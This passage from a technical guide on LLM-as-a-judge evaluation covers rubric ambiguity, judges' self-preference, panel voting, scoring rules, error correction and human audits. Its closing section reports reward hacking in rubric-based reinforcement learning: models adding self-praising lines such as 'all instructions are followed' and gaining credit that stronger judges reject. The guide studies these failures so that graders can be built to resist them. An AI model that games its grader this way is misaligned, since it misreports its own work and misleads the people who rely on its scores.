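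Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim also ran a control. Opus rewrote the same number of clauses in the same way, but these were chosen at random from the clauses it had not already rewritten.

| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with the original | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
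| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Chat | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns give changes in alpha. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows can't be compared with each other. Of the nine results, only the two gains in alpha on the news summaries were significant after correction for multiple tests. So the choice of which clauses Opus rewrote mattered on the summaries, but only for agreement among the judges. Agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones on all three datasets, though these differences could be due to chance.

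Disagreement among judges shows where the rubric is ambiguous, but not which reading people had in mind. Suppose the judges are split on whether "We're so sorry about this!" is calm enough for the café email. A model can get them to agree by adding to the rubric that a calm email has no exclamation marks. But if the people who labelled the emails thought the sentence was fine, all the judges will now be wrong.

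The experiment has some limits. Three of the five judges and the editor were Claude models. On the medical conversations, the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the test items, so a large effect there was unlikely.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same disagreement differently. They delete the disputed criteria. Each criterion gets a score based on how often all the judges agree about it:

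score = (unanimous responses + 1) / (all responses + 2)

In the strictest version, a criterion stays only if it scores at least 0.80. A criterion on which the judges agree for 9 of 10 responses scores 10/12, or 0.83, and stays, while one with agreement on 8 of 10 scores 0.75 and is removed. On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised agreement between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

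The two results are compatible because deleting a criterion removes its verdicts from the count, while rewriting it changes those verdicts. Suppose 80 criteria are clear and the judges match people on 90% of them, while 20 are disputed and the judges match people on only 60%. Overall agreement with people is then 84%. Deleting the disputed criteria raises it to 90% without improving any verdict. Rewriting them could make the judges unanimous and still leave agreement with people at 84%, if the judges settle on the wrong reading as often as the right one.

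Deleting disputed criteria may remove the ones that matter. If judges often split on whether the café email blames someone and that criterion is removed, the score no longer covers blame. On two sets of financial tasks, the strict version kept only 286 of 624 criteria in one and 81 of 195 in the other. Deletion also leaves in place any criterion on which every judge makes the same mistake. In the legal set, a criterion's score only weakly predicted agreement with people (a correlation of 0.127), and the judges marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, compared with 47% for people.

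### Favouring their own family

A judge may also be too generous to responses from its own model or a related one. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models answer the same prompts and judge the responses. They looked only at criteria that a response had actually failed. For each judge, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

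On IFEval, where code supplies the gold labels, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but clearly above 1 for only two, the higher being Qwen3-235B at 1.30. On programming problems, where each criterion was whether the code passed a particular test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was right on 97% of these verdicts overall, so its error rate on other models' code was probably very low, which makes a large ratio easier to reach. Good programmers also make bugs that are harder to spot, which could raise the ratio too, but GPT-5's stayed between 7 and 15 when Pombal and colleagues compared code that was about equally hard to judge. Judges can therefore favour their own outputs even on an objective criterion, if it is hard to check. A model that misreads a problem while writing the code may well misread it again while judging.

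On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own responses 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high, after adjusting for each judge's general leniency. The Llama judges didn't favour themselves. These scores were compared with the majority vote of five judges, not with people's grades. Favouritism was stronger on criteria that described faults and on subjects such as communication. In a separate test on IFEval, it was much stronger when judges compared two responses directly than when they checked criteria.

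Newer models also favor their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. Revealing the names reduced the average gap slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a sample of the questions, so hiding them does not fix the bias.

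Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't certain that the outside judges were closer to the truth. The five criteria were also broad, such as accuracy and usefulness, and the average was about the same without them (1.26). In Lin's study, where most rubrics had an official answer, the two families' judges didn't favor their own family.

### What a panel adds

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would remove most of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far they fall short of this. Nine judges from seven model families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

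effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. In the main test φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Three would be worth 1.7 and five about 2.0, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items in the main test, and its best member on 71.8%. In two other tests the best member was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% compared with 77.7% and 91.2% compared with 88.7%. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed about, which probably makes the judges' errors look more alike than they would on clear criteria.

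Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in rubric grading. The median of three judges was less accurate than the best single judge on all nine of their datasets, by up to 14.7 points on the essays. They also looked at 83 verdicts on which Jev, the judge that gives probabilities, was confident and wrong. The median of the other three judges gave the same wrong answer every time. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the human labels, but a panel can't correct the rest.

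A panel looks better when compared with a typical judge instead of the best one. In *SLR-Eval*, nine pooled judgments agreed with each of two human reviewers more often than a single judgment did, and the single judgment already agreed 89.9% of the time. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five judges from different families was at least as accurate as its members on IFEval and reduced favouritism without eliminating it. These findings don't contradict Kohli's, because a team needs labelled examples to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge. In Lin's study, average reliability was the same with two judges as with six, and a larger panel only made the worst possible choice of judges more reliable.

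Repeated votes from one judge add even less. Peng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on criteria for coding agents. It was usually right on 80.2% of the criteria and usually wrong on the rest. A majority vote makes the judge more reliable on the criteria it usually gets right but less accurate on the others, where its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. No number of repeats would therefore raise its overall accuracy much above 80%.

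### Choosing a judge and paying for a panel

For criteria that state the answer, such as the café's closure dates, it makes sense to start with a cheap recent model and switch to a stronger one only if it fails a test on labelled responses. The money saved can pay for a stronger judge for criteria that require interpretation, such as tone and blame.

The test should report errors separately for each system the judge will compare, because an average can hide a bias. For each system, Wang and colleagues subtract the share of criteria that people marked as met from the share the judge marked as met, then take the gap between the highest and lowest results. Llama 3.1 8B had a respectable macro-F1 of 73.2%, but it scored o3's reports 4.0 points too low and DeepSeek-R1's 6.1 points too high. Those errors would have erased a true 10-point lead for o3 over DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge,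 the gap was only 0.5 points.

The simplest protection against favouritism is to use a judge from outside the model families being compared. If the comparison includes every major family, that isn't possible, and a panel is worth paying for. Three to five judges from different families are enough. Each has to grade every response, or differences in strictness will distort the comparison. If only one judge in a panel of five favours its own model, by 4 points, averaging the five scores cuts the advantage to 0.8.

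A panel is also useful for finding verdicts that a person should check, though unanimous verdicts can still be wrong. If a team has labels showing that one judge is clearly the best, and that judge is unrelated to the models being graded, adding weaker judges will probably lower accuracy. The money would be better spent on having people label more responses.

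## Reporting a score that allows for the judge's errors

Even a well-chosen judge gets some verdicts wrong. The rule that combines the verdicts partly determines how much those errors distort the final score. Changing the rule can also change a ranking, even when every verdict is right.

### How the scoring rule can reverse a ranking

We can grade two versions of the café email with a shortened rubric. Email A's only mistake is saying that the café will be open from 1 to 5 March. Email B gives the right dates, but it is 170 words long and has no bullet points.

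| Criterion | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the café will be closed from 1 to 5 March | 5 | No | Yes |
| Is calm | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 150 words | 1 | Yes | No |
| Lists the tasks as bullet points | 1 | Yes | No |
| Leaves out pay or refers staff to Priya | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Blames a member of staff (a fault) | −4 | No | No |

Counting the absence of a fault as a met criterion, A meets five of the six and B meets four. The share-met score therefore puts A ahead, 0.83 to 0.67. The all-met score gives both emails 0. A weighted score reverses the order:

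weighted score = (sum of the weights of everything present) / (sum of the positive weights)

A scores 4/9, or 0.44, and B scores 7/9, or 0.78. If B had also blamed Dan, it would have lost four points and scored 3/9, or 0.33, below A. Pareto dominance, the rule IF-RewardBench uses to rank responses, doesn't rank either response above the other here, because only B has the right dates and only A has the right length and format.

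*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a more extreme example of the problem with equal weights, in which a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores one that names Paris because the wrong answer comes with a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria also distort the score by rewarding one good feature several times.

Elaborate weights may add little, though. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only how the verdicts were combined, and found no consistent gains from either a second weighting scheme or a hierarchy of criteria. The baseline already used importance ratings from 1 to 5, so the experiment doesn't show that equal weights are just as good.

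Negative weights need care because the denominator leaves them out, so an answer with enough faults can score below zero. In an example from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), an answer earns 50 of 60 possible points and loses 30 for faults, which leaves 20 of 60, or 33.3 out of 100.

An all-met score gives no credit for a partly right answer, which may be useless. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) uses it as the main measure on the grounds that two of three required facts don't answer the question. But the score hides most of the difference between weak systems. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on accounting tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 met 48.0% of the criteria and Grok 4.5 met 40.8%, yet each fully completed 4.1% of its attempts.

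A compromise is to require only the most important criteria. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an attempt passes if it meets every criterion in the top two levels of importance. If the dates and blame were the essential criteria, email B would pass and email A would fail.

Another compromise is a pass mark. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as passed if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3 out of 5. One of the 19 main set-ups ranked 17th by average score but 8th by pass rate. Raising the pass mark from 75% to 95% cut the overall pass rate from 53.9% to 7.4%, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without its pass mark. The ranking was much steadier for pass marks between 75% and 90%.

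Pareto dominance leaves many pairs of responses unranked and gives no total score, so it suits a test of judges better than a leaderboard. In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues had about seven responses per instruction, or about 22 possible pairs. Pareto dominance and a later check for ambiguity left an average of 10.9 pairs per instruction.

### How errors reach the total

Write p for the share of criteria that a system truly meets, s for the judge's pass recall and v for its violation recall. Collot and colleagues' formula for the reported share is then

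q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − v)

Suppose the judge passes 95% of the criteria a system meets (s = 0.95) and catches 60% of the violations (v = 0.60). If the system meets 75 of 100 criteria, the judge passes 71.25 of them on average and wrongly passes 10 of the 25 violations, so the reported score is 81.25%. A system that meets 85 of the criteria gets 86.75%. The reported gap between the two systems is 5.5 points, although the real gap is 10.

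False passes and false alarms balance when p = (1 − v)/(2 − s − v), which is 0.89 here. The judge's score is too high for systems below that point and too low for systems above it. For example, a system that meets 95% of its criteria would score only 92%.

The problem is worse for the all-met score. Suppose each instruction has six criteria, and both the failures and the judge's errors are independent. The weaker system's true all-met score is then 0.75⁶, or 0.178, but the judge's verdicts give 0.8125⁶, or 0.288. Only 13.1% of all responses meet all six criteria and are passed by the judge, so more than half of the responses it passes contain a violation.

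In practice, failures on different criteria are not independent. In the accounting benchmark, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, and the median task had ten. If the failures were independent, the model would fully complete about 0.3% of ten-criterion tasks, but it fully completed 9.5% of its attempts. Failures cluster on hard tasks, and short rubrics are easier to complete. A team that reports an all-met score should therefore measure the judge's errors on whole responses instead of calculating them from its error rates on single criteria.

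### Correcting the reported score

Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (q + v − 1)/(s + v − 1)

For the weaker system, (0.8125 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.4125/0.55, which recovers 0.75.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language model judges and add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the scores and the error rates. They tested the method on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

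*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It correctly classified 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of the rest. Where it reported matches in about 20% of pairs, the correction changed the figure by less than a percentage point. Where it reported 6%, the formula gives 3.3%, because false matches are a large share of the few matches reported. The paper gives both raw and corrected figures, and its conclusions hold with either.

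The correction can fail badly when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels of one kind for a set of films, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. A negative rate means the judge reported fewer positives than its estimated false-positive rate alone would produce. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

### Using the human labels more efficiently

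*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the score without estimating s and v. People label a random sample of the verdicts, and the team subtracts the judge's average excess on that sample from its score on everything else:

p = judge's share on the rest − (judge's share on the sample − people's share on the sample)

If the judge's share on the sample is 81.25% and the people's share is 75%, the correction is 6.25 points. A tuned version starts with the people's share and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's two shares, using a smaller fraction when the judge is worse.

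Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Their formulas give these margins for the weaker system, with 800 labelled verdicts, 3,000 unlabelled ones and independent errors:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.7 points |
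| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 points |
| Tuned version | ±2.5 points |

With this judge, Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on the chatbot votes, where human labels alone had the lower variance for all seven judges. By their formula, when p is 0.75, a judge with two equal recalls needs about 88% on each for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone.

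Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled set has a different mix of met and violated criteria from the set being scored. Suppose the labels come from an older collection in which people marked only half of the criteria as met. The judge would mark 67.5% of those criteria as met, which is 17.5 points too high. Subtracting 17.5 points from 81.25% gives 64%, well below the true 75%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 75%, provided s and v are the same in both sets.

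### Measuring the error rates for each system

That condition often fails because judges tend to miss more violations in better responses. Suppose the judge catches 60% of the weaker system's violations but only 40% of the stronger system's. The stronger system's reported share rises to 0.8975, and the raw gap is 8.5 points. Correcting both systems with v = 0.60 widens the gap to 15.5 points, which is further from the true gap of 10 points than the raw gap was.

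Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows a real comparison going the wrong way. Two judges marked answers to biology exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
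| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only the last method got the direction right, and it made the lead three times too large. The judge was very poor at this task. The sum s + v − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, compared with 0.55 in the running example. Fiedler recommends reporting this sum for each system and the difference between systems. A small difference does not guarantee that shared error rates will give the right result. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, but shared error rates still produced a false lead for Qwen.

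A strong judge makes all of this matter less. Benchek and colleagues had three experts label 1,687 accounting criteria and compared the majority with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 799 | 21 |
| Experts: not met | 28 | 839 |

The judge's pass recall was 97.4% and its violation recall was 96.8%. The judge marked 49.0% of the criteria as met and the experts marked 48.6%, so correcting for the judge's errors would barely change the overall score.

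But the judge's errors were uneven across models. It agreed with the experts on 98.4% of criteria for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published precision and recall imply that about 21 of the 28 wrongly passed violations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which would raise its score by about two points. Benchek and colleagues see no sign of inflation for any model, and the errors for GPT-5.6 Sol come from only 40 of its attempts. Still, two points is more than the 1.1-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the model ranked just above it.

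### Auditing the judge

A team can measure the error rates in seven steps:

1. Fix the judge, prompt, rubric and scoring rule, then grade every response.
2. For each system, draw a random sample of verdicts. If the judge marked few criteria as violated, add extra verdicts of that kind, and record each verdict's chance of selection.
3. Have two people label every sampled criterion independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and have a third settle disagreements. The study of film recommendations showed its labeller the judge's verdicts, and it acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards them.
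4. Weight each label by 1 divided by its chance of selection, then calculate s and v for each system.
5. Correct each system's score.
6. Draw whole instructions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep every system's responses and labels for each one. Repeat the calculation on thousands of such sets, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.
7. Report the raw score, the corrected score and its interval, both recalls with the number of labels behind them, and how the team chose the sample.

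The weights in step 4 are essential because the labeled sample has equal numbers of "violated" and "met" verdicts, while the judge marks only 18.75% of the weaker system's criteria as violated. Suppose people label 200 verdicts of each kind. They will find about 160 real violations among the "violated" verdicts and 25 among the "met" verdicts. Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 160 of 185 violations, or 86%. When each group is weighted by its verdict's share of all criteria, the violations the judge caught make up 15% of all criteria and those it missed make up 10%, which gives the true recall of 60%.

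Labeling extra verdicts of "violated" mainly helps to measure false alarms. The violations that the judge missed are all among the verdicts of "met", so the extra labels should be added to the random sample rather than replace part of it.

Step 6 resamples whole instructions because verdicts on the same response are related. A confusing instruction can cause several errors at once, so treating the verdicts as independent makes the interval too narrow. Benchek and colleagues resample whole tasks 10,000 times, and Han and Kim resample whole articles or conversations. Keeping all the systems' responses to an instruction together also prevents differences in difficulty between instructions from looking like differences between systems.

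### How many labels an audit needs

The number of violations usually sets the size of the audit. The 95% margin for violation recall is roughly

1.96 × √(v(1 − v)/number of violations)

With v = 0.60 and 200 violations, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If a quarter of the criteria are violated, a random sample needs about 800 verdicts to include 200 violations. Halving the margin requires four times as many verdicts. If the judge's errors within an instruction are related, even more are needed.

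A seven-point error in the audit's estimate of violation recall can change the weaker system's corrected score by three or four points. If the true recall is 0.60, the corrected score should be 75%, but it is 71% if the audit finds 0.53 and 78% if the audit finds 0.67.

Each system needs its own sample, so the labeling adds up quickly. Two people who each label 800 verdicts, at a minute per label, would spend about 27 hours in total. If that is too much, the team can audit fewer systems or use smaller samples and report a wider interval. Using one system's error rates for another would also save time, but it is riskier.

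### How much human labels can support

All of these corrections treat the human label as correct. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no labels from 186 doctors on whether medical responses met given criteria. Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

The particular case accounted for 81.8% of the variation in labels, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and differences between doctors for 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outlying doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points, so a few unusually strict or lenient doctors don't explain the disagreement.

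Missing information had a clearer effect. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medical question itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Supplying the missing context should therefore reduce disagreement, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

Noisy labels can make a good judge look lenient. If two doctors make independent errors at the same rate, a 22.5% disagreement rate means that each is wrong about 13% of the time. If a perfect judge grades a system that truly meets 75% of its criteria, and one of these doctors supplies the labels, the judge will seem to have a pass recall of 95% but a violation recall of only 69%, because many of the criteria labelled as violated were actually met. Correcting for the judge's apparent errors would lower the score from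 the correct 75% to 68.5%, the share that the doctor would have marked as met.

If three doctors made independent errors, their majority would be wrong about 5% of the time, and the perfect judge's apparent violation recall would rise to 87%. Real errors probably cluster on borderline cases, so a third label will help less than this. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases have exactly two labels, so most disagreements have no majority. Dropping these disagreements leaves the easier cases and makes a judge look better. Reporting the judge's results on the disagreements separately is more informative.

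Agreement between people also shows how much room a judge has to improve. When Huang and colleagues had two people score parts of a finished task, the judge's kappa with them was 0.628, almost the same as the 0.642 between the two people. On checking whether a web page supported a claim, the judge's kappa was 0.709 and the kappa between people was 0.810. These labels could therefore reveal an improvement in the judge on the second task, but hardly on the first.

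### When to pass a verdict to a person

Besides correcting the total, a team can send the judge's least certain verdicts to people. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-72B on school science answers. The judge graded each answer ten times, and its grade was accepted only if enough runs agreed.

| Grades | Required agreement | Answers the judge kept | Accuracy on those |
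|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Lowest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Right or wrong | Highest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | Lowest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | Highest | 54.0% | 64.1% |

For right-or-wrong grades, the stricter threshold sent another 12.6% of the answers to people for checking. The judge had graded only about 52% of these correctly, so they were well worth checking. With five categories, the threshold sent another 38.8% of the answers, and the judge had graded about 53% of them correctly. People would again find about one error for every two answers they checked, but they would have three times as many answers to check, and more than a third of the grades left to the judge would still be wrong.

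Even at the highest threshold, almost a fifth of the right-or-wrong grades the judge kept were wrong. Running a judge repeatedly can't reveal errors it makes every time, and some judges hardly vary. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 gave almost the same scores on every run, while GPT-6 Luna had a disagreement rate of 0.246 between runs on the news summaries. Agreement within a panel isn't a safe reason to skip human review either, since their panel became more unanimous without agreeing more with people.

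People's time is best spent checking verdicts that could change a decision. They should check an unstable verdict on the café's closure dates, but may not need to check one on the bullet points. Doubtful verdicts matter more when a response is one criterion short of a pass than when it has clearly failed. People should also check a small random sample of the confident verdicts, because this is the only way to find the judge's consistent errors.

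If two people would also disagree about a case, sending it to one of them only replaces one uncertain verdict with another. The team should clarify the criterion or supply the missing context, then grade the affected responses again. Once people overrule the judge, the error rates of the whole process change, so the audit has to measure errors in the final verdicts rather than in the judge's original ones.

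## What happens when a model is trained against the grader

People can review doubtful verdicts when a team grades a few thousand responses, but a training run can need a million, so the judge has to work without human review. Its mistakes also matter more in training, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever the judge credits, including what it credits wrongly.

Suppose a judge catches 60% of violations, and a model violates 25 of every 100 criteria. The judge catches 15 of these and misses 10. If training fixes every violation that lowers the model's reward, the 15 disappear and the 10 remain. The model now meets 90% of its criteria, up from 75%, but the judge's score is 100%. The judge's violation recall on this model has fallen from 60% to zero, although the judge hasn't changed. A team that corrected the new score with error rates measured before training would get the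 wrong estimate of how many criteria the model meets.

The model at least improved in that example, but training can also replace good work with something easier that the judge accepts. If the judge passes any café email that ends "This email is calm and blames nobody", the model can learn to add that sentence, and the rest of the email can then get worse without the judge failing it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises while the responses get no better or get worse.

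### From verdicts to a reward

The usual reward is a weighted share-met score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds what the criterion describes and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum gives points for desirable features, and the second gives points for the absence of faults. With the weights from the shortened café rubric, the email with the wrong dates earns 8/13, or 0.62, and the long email without bullet points earns 11/13, or 0.85. Subtracting points for faults instead would lower the reward of every response to an instruction by the same amount. The responses would rank in the same order, but the reward could fall below 0, which it can't with this formula.

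*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one instruction, often 16.
2. The judge grades each response against the rubric, and the formula turns the verdicts into a reward.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
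4. Training makes the wording of above-average responses more likely and that of below-average responses less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move at once.
5. The model goes on to new instructions, and the cycle repeats, typically for several hundred steps.

The third step can magnify a small mistake. Suppose 16 emails deserve the same reward, but the judge wrongly credits one of them with meeting an extra criterion. That email ends up with +3.9 and each of the others with −0.26, so the one wrong verdict determines what the model learns from that instruction. The numbers are the same whether the criterion has a weight of 1 or 5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference.

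### Early results in favour

Training on rubric scores can still work well. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to write checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. The 72B model received responses of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, wrote two responses to each instruction, and the 72B model scored both on every item. Where code could check an item, the result also counted toward the score. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the 7B model to prefer the better response in each pair.

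| Benchmark | Before training | Same judge, no checklist | With checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

The middle column is the useful comparison, because the same large model supplied the scores with and without checklists. Training on its scores without a checklist made the small model slightly worse on every benchmark. A leading *reward model*, a model trained to predict which response people prefer, beat checklists on AlpacaEval, raising the score to 44.8, but it lowered the FollowBench score. Checklists were the only method to improve all five benchmarks.

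This was also a fairly easy test of the judge. It scored all the responses before training began, so training could not teach the small model to exploit the judge's weaknesses through repeated attempts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO, in which the judge grades new responses at every step. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Other models had written the rubrics with access to a reference answer. Compared with training on the judge's overall ratings alone, the best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

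In that method the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up separate verdicts. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench responses, so some of the 31% gain may come from answers that suited that judge. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

### Responses that praise themselves

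*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the judge as well as the model. Its benchmark has 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by experts, and o3-mini checks whether each response meets every item in its rubric. For training, one version of Llama 4 Maverick wrote the rubrics and another judged the responses. The judge first learned from experts' verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, close to o3-mini's 0.723.

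Trained with this judge, a third copy of Maverick improved from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%. This training rewarded the model only when it met every criterion. Rewarding it for the share of criteria it met gave a lower AdvancedIF score, 53.6%, partly because AdvancedIF itself only credits responses that meet every criterion. But the share-based reward did better on one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%), so it isn't clear which reward is better.

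Early in the project, the model began to write things like "all instructions are followed" in its responses, and the judge gave it credit. He et al. added two criteria to every rubric: the response must be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluation, and its last sentence must be complete.

He et al. give the example of a request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the two extra criteria, the model followed most jokes with a note explaining which requirements the joke met. It then announced a revision, repeated the whole set several times, and ran out of space in the middle of a joke. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped. He et al. report that the criteria fully solved the problem, but they support this with examples, not counts.

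Training the judge helped with a similar fault. The user wanted a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The model trained against the original judge rewrote the invitation repeatedly while discussing its punctuation. The model trained against the improved judge wrote one clean invitation, but it used ten exclamation marks, an error that a short program would have caught.

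An early sign of the same problem appeared in the checklist study, where the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added one requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. The response had to address the request directly, without padding and in a suitable tone.

### Credit that stronger judges reject

These fixes deal with tricks that somebody noticed. Mahmoud and colleagues set out to measure the tricks that go unnoticed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics but were not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of medical criteria and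 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at responses to 300 test questions and found the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

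For example, suppose the judge newly credits a café email for its dates (weight 5) and its bullet points (weight 1). If all three reference judges mark the dates as wrong, the rate is 5/6, or 83%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the model's newly gained credit was wrong by this standard. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

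The rate could rise somewhat even if the model weren't getting better at fooling the judge. Some criteria change from unmet to met only because the judge is inconsistent, and these make up a larger share of the new credit once real improvement slows. But random changes go in both directions, so they wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the reference judges' scores had levelled off.

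HealthBench gives a check with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-4.1 graded responses to the same 1,000 conversations throughout the two medical runs:

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200, halfway through the run, and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained. The model still finished well above where it started.

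### Three recurring errors

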